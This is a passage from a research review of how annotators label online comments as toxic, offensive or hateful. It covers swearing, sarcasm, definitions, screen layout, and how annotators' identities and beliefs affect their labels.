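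The original Social Bias labels matched the relaxed reading on 86 texts and the strict one on 54, so the original annotators were probably not just looking for bad words. Two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, matched the strict labels more often (on 75% and 83% of the texts) than the relaxed labels (58% for each). The exercise was small, with only three of the researchers labelling the Social Bias texts, and they may have found it hard to ignore meaning. Arhin and colleagues report labelling a joke about child abuse offensive under the strict reading, though it contains no obviously offensive word.

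Word-spotting also assumes that people have similar word lists. Pachinger and colleagues had master's students mark every vulgar passage in 1,983 Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's data, and their agreement was close to chance (alpha 0.05). The students' definition of vulgarity was "rude, obscene, foul or boorish language" unfit for civilised discourse, which consists mostly of nested terms. The researchers then examined 50 passages that three students had marked and two had not. They judged 10 clearly vulgar and 6 clearly not. Another 17 depended on the reader's taste, as with "dumb", and 15 on how the writer used the word. Some of the disagreement must come from oversight, since two of the five students missed each of the 10 clear cases.

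Swearing also featured in disagreements over whole tweets. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) examines 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had disagreed about offensiveness. A linguist assigned each tweet a probable cause of disagreement, and about two thirds fell under "subjectivity", which covered personal bias, swearing and threats. The paper gives a finer breakdown for about 1,750 of the tweets, with 729 under personal bias and 427 under swearing. One example predicted that the second wave of Covid-19 was "about to be a bitch". Some people apparently count any swearword as offensive, while others count only swearing that could hurt someone.

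These causes are educated guesses. Nobody asked the crowdworkers for their reasons, and a second linguist who labelled 200 of the tweets reached a kappa of 0.59 with the first. The linguists also didn't examine tweets that the crowdworkers had agreed on. Swearing might be just as common in those tweets, in which case it would explain little of the disagreement.

### Sarcasm

For *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) had 588 crowdworkers label 44,355 comments from a Canadian newspaper, the *Globe and Mail*. The workers said whether each comment had a place in a healthy online conversation, then answered separate questions on whether it was sarcastic, hostile, condescending, dismissive, intended to antagonise, or an unfair generalisation.

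In the newspaper data, sarcasm had slightly negative correlations with the other traits and very little correlation with "unhealthy", but in the data on hateful, offensive and toxic comments it was associated with "toxic". Priming is unlikely to explain the weak link with "unhealthy", because the questionnaire's introduction listed sarcasm first among the characteristics that may lead to unhealthy conversations. If that had any effect, it should have strengthened the link.

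The two studies may conflict partly because they define sarcasm differently. Price and colleagues told workers that sarcasm could be playful or harsh, and included any comment that means something different from what it literally says. Under the earlier study's codebook, a sarcastic comment had to be meant to hurt or criticise. Including friendly jokes would weaken the link between sarcasm and harmful content.

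Price and colleagues calculated the correlations using only comments with at least one of the six traits. Any comment in that pool that isn't sarcastic must have at least one of the other five, so even unrelated traits will tend to look negatively correlated. The result for "unhealthy" therefore compares sarcastic comments with hostile, condescending or dismissive ones, and sarcastic comments may still have been unhealthy more often than ordinary comments were. This would be easy to check because the dataset is public. But the same restriction applied to every trait, and hostility and antagonism still correlated with "unhealthy", so sarcasm does seem to be less closely tied to it than those two traits.

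Vocabulary is little help to annotators. In *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations*, Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues (2021) ran the newspaper comments through a program that uses a word list to score emotional tone from −1 to +1. Hostile comments averaged −0.18 and healthy ones +0.04, but sarcastic ones averaged highest, at +0.10. Someone looking for unpleasant words would therefore miss many sarcastic comments.

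Recognising sarcasm often requires knowing what the writer was responding to, but most projects show annotators the comment alone. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) tested how context affects annotators' judgements, using 1,500 comments that moderators had removed from Reddit. Some crowdworkers saw only the comment, while others also saw the title and image of the post above it. The researchers asked about sarcasm as well as toxicity because many of the comments seemed sarcastic, and they expected this to affect the toxicity judgements.

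Workers who saw the context judged a higher proportion of the samples toxic. But the first question they answered was about the whole sample, so an unpleasant image or title could have led them to answer "toxic" even if the context didn't change how they read the comment. The result is decent evidence that context changes labels, but weaker evidence that it reveals toxicity in the comments that workers would otherwise miss.

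Madhyastha and colleagues also settled part of the ambiguity about humour before labelling began. Workers had to get at least seven of eight practice examples right, one of which was a racist remark, presented as a joke, whose correct answer was "toxic". Without such guidance, as in the DeepMind study, annotators have to decide for themselves whether joking excuses a remark, so sarcasm could plausibly count as toxic in one dataset and harmless in another.

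### Insults and hostility

The datasets agree most on this question. In the newspaper comments, "unhealthy" correlated clearly with hostility and the intention to insult or antagonise, but very little with condescension, dismissiveness or unfair generalisation. This fits the earlier finding that name-calling and insults made annotators more likely to apply each of the three harm categories.

Annotators' reliance on hostility or insults isn't evidence that they were filling a gap in the definition, though. Price and colleagues told workers that comments in a healthy conversation are "not overly hostile", so anyone who went by hostility was following the instructions. Pachinger and colleagues likewise defined an offensive comment as an insult or an incitement to hate or violence.

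Naming the feature did not make it easy to recognise. For most of the 60 posts that split Pachinger and colleagues' students three to two, the difficulty was deciding whether something was an insult. Others raised problems like those in the DeepMind study. Five posts quoted toxic language, three were abusive about the writer, and four lacked context. Five told somebody to leave the conversation, which comes close to Jigsaw's test for toxicity but is not obviously an insult. The researchers thought that 11 of the 60 had a clear answer, so some of the split votes were probably mistakes.

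In the newspaper data, a comment calling someone an ignorant "∗sshole" received the final label "not needlessly hostile". Price and colleagues call this an obvious error, and carelessness is the simplest explanation. But the question asked about *needless* hostility, so a worker could have decided that the target deserved the insult.

### Threats

The link between threats and "toxic" was one of the stronger results in the original study, but the other datasets barely test it. Price and colleagues didn't ask about threats. Pachinger and colleagues wanted milder cases, so they left out comments that Jigsaw's annotators had labelled as threats. Sandri and colleagues' linguist gave threatening language as the main cause of disagreement for only 41 of roughly 1,750 tweets, and one of their examples just tells someone that they are going to jail.

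Where threats appear in other datasets, the instructions usually mention them. Welbl and colleagues described threatening language to their annotators, and Madhyastha and colleagues' definition of "toxic" gave threatening a person as an example. Annotators who label a threat toxic under those definitions are following instructions. So only one dataset still suggests that annotators judge whether a comment is "likely to make readers want to leave" by whether it contains a threat.

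### Who or what the comment is aimed at

Pachinger and colleagues also had students mark the words that named the target of each offensive comment. Agreement was slightly worse than chance (alpha = −0.05), mostly because the instructions were unclear about where to put the mark. When the researchers checked 30 passages that three students had marked and two had not, 29 did name a target. In 16 of the 30 cases, the comment mentioned the target several times, and some students marked the first mention while others marked the one nearest the insult.

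Annotators agree more when they can pick the target from a list. In *Annotation Scheme and Evaluation*, Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk, Žitnik and colleagues (2023) had nine volunteers, most with a background in linguistics, annotate documents containing 1,264 sentences. The volunteers agreed more on the type of target (kappa 0.43) than on the category of offence, such as insulting, abusive or hate speech (kappa 0.32), though neither score is good.

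Annotators who agree on a comment's target may still disagree about how much the target should matter. Some of Pachinger and colleagues' students seem to have treated ridicule of a person's edits as milder than ridicule of the person, and Welbl and colleagues' annotators were unsure how to label rudeness towards Nazis. The speaker's identity can matter too. Arhin and colleagues added a third reading, in which they imagined that a member of the group mentioned in the text had written it. Compared with the relaxed reading, this changed four labels in the Social Bias sample, three in HateXplain and none in Jigsaw. These are surprisingly few changes, but they only reflect how a handful of researchers judged imagined speakers, and the samples may have contained few reclaimed slurs.

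### Which traits people recognise reliably

Price and colleagues measured agreement separately for each question, which makes their dataset the best of these for comparing traits. They also measured how well one worker's held-out answers matched the combined answers of the others, on a scale where 0.5 is what guessing would score and 1 is a perfect match.

| Question | Comments labelled "yes" | Alpha | One worker against the rest |
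|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to insult, antagonise, provoke or troll | 4.7% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Condescending | 5.5% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Needlessly hostile | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Unfair generalisation | 2.0% | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Sarcastic | 4.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Dismissive | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Unhealthy overall | 7.5% | 0.26 | 0.62 |

By the usual convention, workers did not recognise any of these traits reliably. The traits also rank differently on the two measures, with antagonism first on alpha but fifth on the other. But on both measures, the specific questions produced more agreement than the general one.

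Quality control may account for part of that gap. Price and colleagues mixed in test comments with known answers and discarded all the work of anyone whose accuracy fell to 78% or below. Most of these tests concerned the specific traits, and very few concerned healthiness. The procedure therefore removed people with unusual ideas about sarcasm or dismissiveness, but did little to reduce disagreement about what a healthy conversation is.

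The table also fits poorly with the theory that annotators agree more when they can observe what a question is about. The question with the highest alpha was about the writer's intention, which the workers couldn't see. Agreement was no better on whether a comment generalises about a group, which is visible in the text. Workers may infer hostile intentions from wording so readily that the intention question works like one about the text. Dismissiveness fits the theory better, because it depends on whether the writer had good reason to reject an earlier comment that the workers couldn't see, and it had the lowest agreement of the six traits.

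In pilot tests, Price and colleagues found that longer and more precise definitions produced neither more agreement nor better data. They got the best results by relying on the workers' own understanding, with a brief explanation where needed. They give no figures for these pilots, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on the results.

People may also overestimate how well they can tell traits apart. Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how hard it was to distinguish pairs of labels, from 1 (very easy) to 9 (not at all easy). Among the categories, offensive and abusive averaged 7.5, and offensive and insulting 7.2. The hardest pair of traits, hostile and hateful, averaged only 5.4. But agreement on the main trait (kappa 0.29) was slightly lower than agreement on the categories. The comparison is a little unfair because volunteers could list up to three traits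 in order, and two people who chose the same traits in a different order would have counted as disagreeing.

### Did the definitions cause these patterns?

As in the original study, correlations between features and labels can't show what annotators fall back on. An annotator might call a hostile comment unhealthy because the definition mentions hostility, or because they would use the word that way anyway.

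Comparing datasets doesn't solve the problem, because the comments, the annotators, the label word and the definition usually all change at once. For example, Madhyastha and colleagues defined "toxic" as "hurtful, derogatory or obscene", while the crowdworkers in the original study saw almost the same words as the definition of "offensive". If the two sets of labels turned out to depend on different features, the cause could be the label word, the switch to removed Reddit comments, or the new group of workers.

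Pachinger and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison because their students relabelled comments that Jigsaw's annotators had already judged. The largest disagreement was over 155 comments that Jigsaw's annotators had labelled toxic but the students had labelled neither offensive nor vulgar. The researchers reread 50 of these and attributed only 8 to Jigsaw's broader definition, including comments that accused someone of lying. They judged 14 others not toxic at all and 12 a matter of opinion, and found that the students had missed vulgar language in 8 more.

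By that count, the definition explains about one in six of the conflicts, fewer than apparent labelling mistakes do. The share would probably be higher if the 50 had included comments that the students found vulgar but not offensive. Those comments also had Jigsaw's toxic label, and the two definitions differ most on swearing that isn't aimed at anyone.

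## Does changing the definition change the labels?

Researchers have to give different people different instructions for the same texts to isolate the effect of a definition. Few have done this with harmful comments. Their experiments suggest that a definition of a sentence or two does little to make annotators agree, though one experiment found that detailed guidelines helped a great deal. Changing the definition of a label while keeping its name can also change how people apply it, but the best evidence for this comes from studies of news articles. Screen layout alone can change the share of comments labelled hateful or offensive by several percentage points, so a small difference between two datasets is weak evidence of what their definitions did.

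### A definition compared with none

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) studied German tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe. They first labelled 541 tweets themselves, with two of six researchers reading each one. All six knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their agreement was low (alpha 0.38).

They then asked 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets, randomly giving each person one of two surveys. In one, 25 people saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and judged the tweets by that rule. In the other, 31 people saw no definition and gave their personal opinion. Everyone also said whether Twitter should ban each tweet and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6.

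| Question | Saw the definition | Saw no definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 32.6% yes | 40.3% yes |
| Should be banned | 32.6% yes | 17.6% yes |
| Offensiveness (mean) | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Agreement was very low throughout, with alphas from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

The difference in hate speech labels could be due to chance (p = 0.26), but an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect. Based on a rough calculation from the p-value, the results are compatible with the definition raising the share of hate speech labels by up to about 6 percentage points or lowering it by up to about 21. The researchers also found a strong correlation (0.895) between the two groups' shares of "hate speech" answers for each tweet, and concluded that both groups were judging the same thing. That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation can't rule out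 a change in how readily people labeled tweets as hate speech, because it would stay the same if the definition made everyone stricter by the same amount.

The definition most clearly affected answers about banning. People who saw it were nearly twice as likely to want a ban, and they answered the hate speech and ban questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues think these participants partly adjusted their own opinions to match the definition. A simpler explanation is that Twitter's definition lists things users "may not" do, so anyone who had just decided that a tweet broke the rule would probably also say Twitter should ban it. The offensiveness ratings, which have no such connection to the rule, barely changed.

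### Own opinions, a short definition, or full guidelines

The survey without a definition used descriptive annotation, and the one with a definition used prescriptive annotation. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* and argued that every project should choose one.

A descriptive dataset works like an opinion survey. Disagreement is part of the result, so a project that keeps only the majority label discards much of what it set out to collect. The approach is expensive because representing a population's views on a single comment takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. Sincere minority opinions are also hard to distinguish from mistakes.

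Under the prescriptive approach, the project writes down one view and asks annotators to apply it whether or not they share it. This suits a company that wants a classifier to enforce its own policy. Disagreement then means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. For example, in *ALTO* (2026), a dataset of online abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, the researchers discussed disagreements with their annotators after each of the first two batches and found that their definition of "gendered" content did not properly cover female slurs aimed at men. They revised the guidelines, and the annotators went back over the earlier texts.

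According to Röttger and colleagues, most datasets fall in between and so serve neither purpose well. They put Davidson and colleagues' hate speech data in this group because its instructions combined a brief definition with subjective criteria such as the writer's intent. The instructions for labelling comments as hateful, offensive or toxic were also mixed, since they gave definitions but asked what workers perceived.

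To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 British crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table gives the agreement within each group, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The last column is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in the paper.

| Group | Question and instructions | Agreement | Kappa | Share of the rarer label |
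|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 | about 20% |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | about 20% |
| Full guidelines | The same question, with a link to detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | about 17% |

The paper does not report how many tweets each group called hateful. But kappa depends on how common each label is, so one can work backwards. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators, $\kappa$ is kappa, and $p$ is the share of "hateful" labels, then

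$$2p(1-p) = \frac{1-P_o}{1-\kappa}$$

For the own-opinion group, the right-hand side is 0.261 divided by 0.80, or 0.33, so $p$ is about 20% or about 80%. The formula doesn't show which, or whether the rarer label was the same in every group. The guidelines may therefore have barely changed the share of tweets labeled hateful, or raised it from a small minority to a large majority. The researchers released the labels, so this would be easy to check.

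The short definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. Annotators given this definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction fall back on their own views. The definition left room for this because "abusive" itself needs defining and the only example of a protected group was women.

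The full guidelines had a very large effect, but two features of the experiment probably exaggerate it. First, Davidson and colleagues' annotators had split two to one on all 200 tweets. On an ordinary sample, with many easy tweets, people would have agreed more without guidelines, leaving less room for improvement. Second, in the prompts printed in the paper's appendix, only the full-guidelines group was asked to judge objectively and disregard their personal feelings. The guidelines probably caused most of the effect, but the experiment can't separate their influence from that of this request.

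### A note about dialect

An instruction can also influence labels by telling annotators how to interpret particular words. African American English, for example, includes words that outsiders consider offensive but that are harmless within the dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether pointing this out would change the ratings. They took 1,351 tweets from two existing datasets and collected five ratings per tweet for each of three versions of the task.

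The control version showed only the tweet. The dialect version added a computer's guess at the tweet's dialect, and the race version added a guess at the writer's race. Workers then said whether the tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could be considered offensive to anyone. They could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". These are the "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| Version | Workers | Offensive to you | Offensive to anyone |
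|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 110 | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 143 | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Race | 81 | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both notes significantly lowered ratings on the question about anyone, but only the race note did so on the question about oneself. Agreement between workers (kappa) was 0.48 on the question about anyone and 0.30 on the question about oneself. Sap and colleagues do not report these figures separately for each version, so it is unclear whether the notes made workers agree more.

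Besides supplying missing context, the notes told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and examples in the race version marked tweets containing such words as not toxic. Some workers may have read the tweets differently, while others may have just followed the instructions. The researchers also point out that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three quarters of the workers were white. Each version had its own workers, but the paper does not describe assigning them at random.

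The notes are useful for studying what definitions do because they named a feature of the tweet and explained how to treat it, which a phrase such as "hurtful, derogatory" does not do. If workers followed the notes, ratings should have fallen mainly for tweets containing the words in question. Sap and colleagues do not report that comparison, so ratings may instead have fallen for all tweets in the dialect.

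The wording of the two questions mattered more than the notes. In the control version, the share of "yes" answers was 16 points higher for "anyone" than for "you", although the same workers judged the same tweets. Some gap is expected, because "anyone" requires only one offended person. Still, the gap suggests that the versions of Jigsaw's definition, in which a toxic comment may make "you", "someone" or "people" leave, could produce quite different labels.

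### How much layout and question order matter

Even if the definitions stay the same, annotators may answer differently when the questions appear in another order or on separate screens. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, measured this with 917 American annotators and 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task, all with the same definitions and examples. They collected three judgements of every tweet in each version, which came to 44,900 after a few were lost.

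| Layout | Annotators | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 184 | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 183 | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 182 | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 179 | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 189 | 59.0% | 31.8% |

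These figures don't directly measure the effect of wording, but they give a size to compare it with. The largest gap between layouts was 7.4 percentage points for "offensive" and 6.7 for "hateful". Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, calculated standard deviations of 3.3 and 2.7 points across the five versions, and found more variation when language models did the labelling. A five-point difference between two datasets with different layouts could therefore arise without any difference in their definitions. If a new definition changes the share by five points in an experiment with a fixed layout, the effect may be real, but a change of layout could produce one just as large.

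Some of the variation comes from having different people in each group. If individual annotators' rates of saying "yes" had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the averages of groups of 180 would vary by about 1.5 points even with identical layouts. But layout can matter more than it did here. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by some of the same researchers in which annotators called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

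Ross and colleagues found an eight-point difference in hate speech labels, which is about as large as these layout effects. Sap and colleagues found larger differences of 9 and 12 points for "anyone", but the comparison is loose because their workers could also answer "maybe" and the figures cover only one dialect.

Annotators applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that they may have ticked one box and moved on, or may have focused on the differences between the labels because they saw them together. The crowdworkers who judged whether comments were hateful, offensive and toxic could less easily stop after one tick, because they had to answer yes or no for every category.

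The definitions may have increased the effect of the layout. The instructions described offensive language as "highly offensive to certain individuals or groups" but not meeting the requirements for hate speech, then gave an example of a tweet that was both. Annotators had to decide whether the categories could overlap, and showing both options on one screen may have led some to choose only one. A clear rule about overlap might have reduced the effect, but the study didn't test this because all five versions used the same text.

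Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from each pair of layouts. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for "offensive" and from 0.48 to 0.60 for "hateful". These figures may overstate the effect of layout, because different people labeled each version and only three judged each tweet in each version. The researchers didn't repeat any version with new annotators, so we can't tell how much better two runs of the same layout would have agreed.

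### Did the layouts change what classifiers learned?

Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout, using an older language model called BERT. Each classifier learned from 2,250 tweets and labelled the other 750. They repeated the training ten times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance.

The classifiers were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets that have the label and on tweets that don't. Against test labels from all five layouts, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for "offensive" and from 0.68 to 0.70 for "hateful". For "offensive", the classifiers trained on the one-screen labels performed worst and disagreed most with the others.

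Kern and colleagues found that classifiers for "offensive" had no advantage on test labels from the layout they were trained on. They should have had one if each layout had led annotators to a different idea of "offensive". The classifiers for "hateful" also agreed with each other more (alpha 0.75 to 0.84) than the majority labels had, probably because each one learned from thousands of judgements, so individual annotators' quirks partly cancelled out. All this suggests that layout mainly affected how readily people applied a label, and had less effect on which tweets they thought deserved it most.

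That would be reassuring for someone who only wants to rank comments from worst to best, but not for a project that reports what percentage of comments are hateful, since the percentage depends on where annotators draw the line. A new definition could have a different effect from a new layout. If it led annotators to look for something else, classifiers trained on each definition's labels should do better on test labels from that same definition. The same comparison could test this.

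### Experiments with different definitions

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the wording of definitions given to human annotators, and none appears to cover hateful, offensive or toxic comments. Recent work more often varies the instructions given to language models. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), for example, swaps competing definitions and compares the effect with that of paraphrasing a single definition. The experiments on people lack this control. The *ALTO* researchers changed a definition partway through and relabelled the same texts, but they kept only the latest labels, which ruled out even a rough before-and-after comparison.

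The closest experiment on people concerns bias in the news. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans each read six articles from a set of 300 and rate four kinds of bias from 1 to 6. For each kind, the researchers wrote three definitions with different meanings, each in a short and a long version. Participants saw one of the six at random. The question used the same label, such as "linguistic bias", whichever definition they saw.

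The definition made the most difference for linguistic bias. Ratings averaged 3.77 when the definition was about loaded word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that hides who is responsible, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels for people. For gender bias, ratings averaged 2.33 when the definition was about who gets quoted as an expert, compared with about 2.02 for the other two definitions. Changing the definition shifted ratings by only about 0.2 points for political bias and for bias through missing or one-sided context. The length of the definition had a significant effect only for linguistic bias, where longer definitions raised the average rating from 3.24 to 3.50.

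This is good evidence that people pay attention to what a definition says rather than just applying their everyday sense of a word. But Wessel and colleagues deliberately chose very different definitions, and two definitions of "offensive" would often be more similar. People also gave the 24 definitions similar ratings for clarity, so the experiment compares definitions with different meanings, not vague definitions with precise ones.

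A definition can change the ratings without making people agree. Among people who saw the same definition of the same kind of bias, agreement (alpha) was only 0.39 overall and 0.17 for linguistic bias, where the choice of definition mattered most. Researchers who measure only agreement could therefore wrongly conclude that a definition had no effect.

### How much detail does it take?

The evidence that a short definition improves agreement is poor. Twitter's rule did not consistently help Ross and colleagues' participants agree, and the one-sentence definition did not help Röttger and colleagues' annotators agree. A short definition might still be worth including because it can change what people look for, but it is unlikely to settle borderline cases.

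A more detailed definition does not necessarily improve agreement much. Wessel and colleagues found an alpha of 0.40 with long definitions and 0.35 with short ones, and Price and colleagues' pilot tests with newspaper comments suggested the same. But agreement among Röttger and colleagues' annotators rose from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.78 with full guidelines.

These results may fit together if the kind of detail matters more than the amount. Wessel and colleagues' long versions explained the same idea at greater length and gave three examples instead of one. The researchers deliberately left out difficult cases and examples of what *not* to count, because these might have changed the meaning. Röttger and colleagues say that guidelines for prescriptive annotation should instead explain how to choose between labels. A rule might settle how to label a quotation or a reclaimed slur, as Welbl and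 colleagues expected, whereas a third example of an obvious insult won't.

Nobody seems to have tested directly how many rules annotators need. The jump in agreement came from a single comparison between one sentence and a full set of guidelines. Perhaps two well-chosen rules would have produced most of the improvement, or annotators needed all of them. Adding the rules one at a time would show where agreement starts to rise and whether some rules matter much more than others.

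### Why agreement doesn't show what annotators looked for

Suppose 50 of 200 tweets contain a slur and 50 attack a group of people, including 20 that do both. Following different guidelines, one team of annotators labels every slur as hateful, and another labels every attack on a group as hateful. If everyone follows their guidelines perfectly, each team will have an internal kappa of 1 and label 25% of the tweets hateful. But the teams will disagree on 60 tweets, and kappa between them will be only 0.20. Neither the agreement within each team nor the share of tweets labeled hateful would show that the teams were using different definitions.

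Annotators may not use the feature that the guidelines name, and could agree just as well if they all relied on swearwords instead. Röttger and colleagues' full guidelines may well have led annotators to use the intended features, but a kappa of 0.78 can't confirm this because it measures only agreement.

To test whether a definition changes which features of a tweet influence its label, researchers would need to record those features separately, as Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues did for sarcasm, threats and insults, and compare how well they predict the labels under each set of instructions. None of these studies reports such an analysis. Ross and colleagues collected some relevant evidence by letting participants who rated a tweet 4 or higher for offensiveness say which words had offended them, but the paper does not report their answers.

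## How much depends on who does the labelling?

Annotators using the same definition can still label the same comment differently. Some apply a label more readily than others, a difference that testing specialists call severity. They may also weigh features differently, so that one annotator reacts strongly to swearing but hardly notices sarcasm. Annotators may also agree because they share a default idea of harm that the definition didn't give them.

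Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments. They differ in severity if one calls 30 comments toxic and the other calls only 15 of those 30 toxic. They weigh features differently if each calls 20 toxic, but one picks comments with swearing and the other picks sarcastic ones. They share a default if both call every comment with a swearword toxic, although the label was meant only for attacks on people.

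Differences in severity and weighting lower kappa and alpha, but a default that all annotators share doesn't, because those measures only compare annotators with one another. Regressions on annotators' age, race or politics can't detect it either, since they explain differences between people. For example, if every crowdworker treated sarcasm as toxic, the data on hateful, offensive and toxic comments could still show no rater effect. To find a shared default, researchers need a comparison from outside the pool, such as labels made with a codebook, by a different population, or under new instructions.

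### Beliefs matter more for some posts than for others

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, researchers had 641 American crowdworkers rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing that didn't refer to any identity group. The researchers wanted readers' own perceptions, so they gave no definition of toxicity. The crowdworkers then answered questions about their beliefs.

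The table shows how those beliefs correlated with each person's average offensiveness rating. A dash means that the researchers found no significant correlation.

| Annotator trait | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | – |
| Conservative, not liberal | −0.37 | 0.17 |
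| Traditionalism | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Conservatives and traditionalists tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive than other annotators did, and the swearing as more offensive. A difference in strictness alone would have shifted both ratings in the same direction, so these annotators were weighing the two kinds of content differently.

The results for African American English are much weaker than those for anti-Black posts, although the paper's summary presents them together. People with more racist beliefs rated the dialect posts as slightly more racist (r = 0.09), which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. None of the measured traits was significantly related to how offensive people found these posts, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly either. For anti-Black posts, the correlation between racist beliefs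 and ratings of racism was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. That correlation uses ratings averaged over five posts, so the correlation with any single rating would probably be lower.

The strongest correlation is also partly built into the questions. The scale of racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists. One of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and people who agree with that are unlikely to call the post racist.

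In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Unlike the first set, these posts could contain swearing or slurs. The gap between conservatives' and liberals' racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts containing a reclaimed slur, so the vocabulary may explain some of the apparent reaction to the dialect.

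The researchers also compared the ratings with Perspective's toxicity scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in racist beliefs (0.17). This difference would be worrying in a moderation tool, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

### Pools of annotators chosen by identity

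Goyal and colleagues gave all their annotators the same definitions and varied who did the labelling. One pool identified as LGBTQ, one as African American, and a comparison pool as neither. Five people from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. The odds ratios below are for the comparison pool relative to each of the other two, so a value under 1 means the comparison pool was less likely to apply the label. The last two columns show how often the pools' average ratings of a comment differed by at least one point.

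| Label | Odds ratio, against LGBTQ pool | Odds ratio, against African American pool | Large gap with LGBTQ pool | Large gap with African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

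Most of these effects are small. The ratio for threats looks larger, but if the African American pool had labelled 2% of comments as threats, the comparison pool would have labelled about 1.4%.

The averages could understate the disagreement, because each pool rated some comments as more toxic than the other pool did. One commenter wrote about feeling afraid for gay relatives. Four of the five comparison annotators called this toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did. Another commenter described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, which all five LGBTQ annotators and none of the comparison annotators called toxic. These examples come from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so they don't show how common such disagreements are.

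Chance alone could produce many of the large gaps. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two groups of five people from the same pool would differ by at least a point on about 11% of comments. The actual standard deviation may be smaller, since most comments were not toxic. Anyone with the released data could check by shuffling each comment's 15 ratings among the pools and counting the large gaps that remain.

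Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of comments with a large gap between the pools' toxicity ratings mentioned an identity group, against about 49% of those with no gap. They recommend using specialised pools for such comments. But two thirds of all the comments mentioned one of the groups by design, so the share was only slightly higher than average among comments with large gaps. The two figures differ mainly because the share was well below average among comments on which the pools matched exactly, many of which were probably bland.

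The pools may also have been more alike than the populations they came from. A recruitment company tested candidates on 50 questions, explained their mistakes, and kept the most accurate. The researchers left ambiguous questions about the two identity groups out of the test, but the training could still have given all three pools a common idea of toxicity.

### Estimating severity separately from the comment

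Researchers who know how strict each annotator is can correct for it. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* for 50,070 comments labelled by 11,143 American crowdworkers. They used a Rasch model, a statistical model that testing specialists also use to adjust for strict and lenient examiners.

For *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) began by splitting hate speech into ten questions. These covered sentiment, disrespect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacked or defended a group, and whether it was hate speech. The researchers numbered the answers so that a higher number always meant more hatred.

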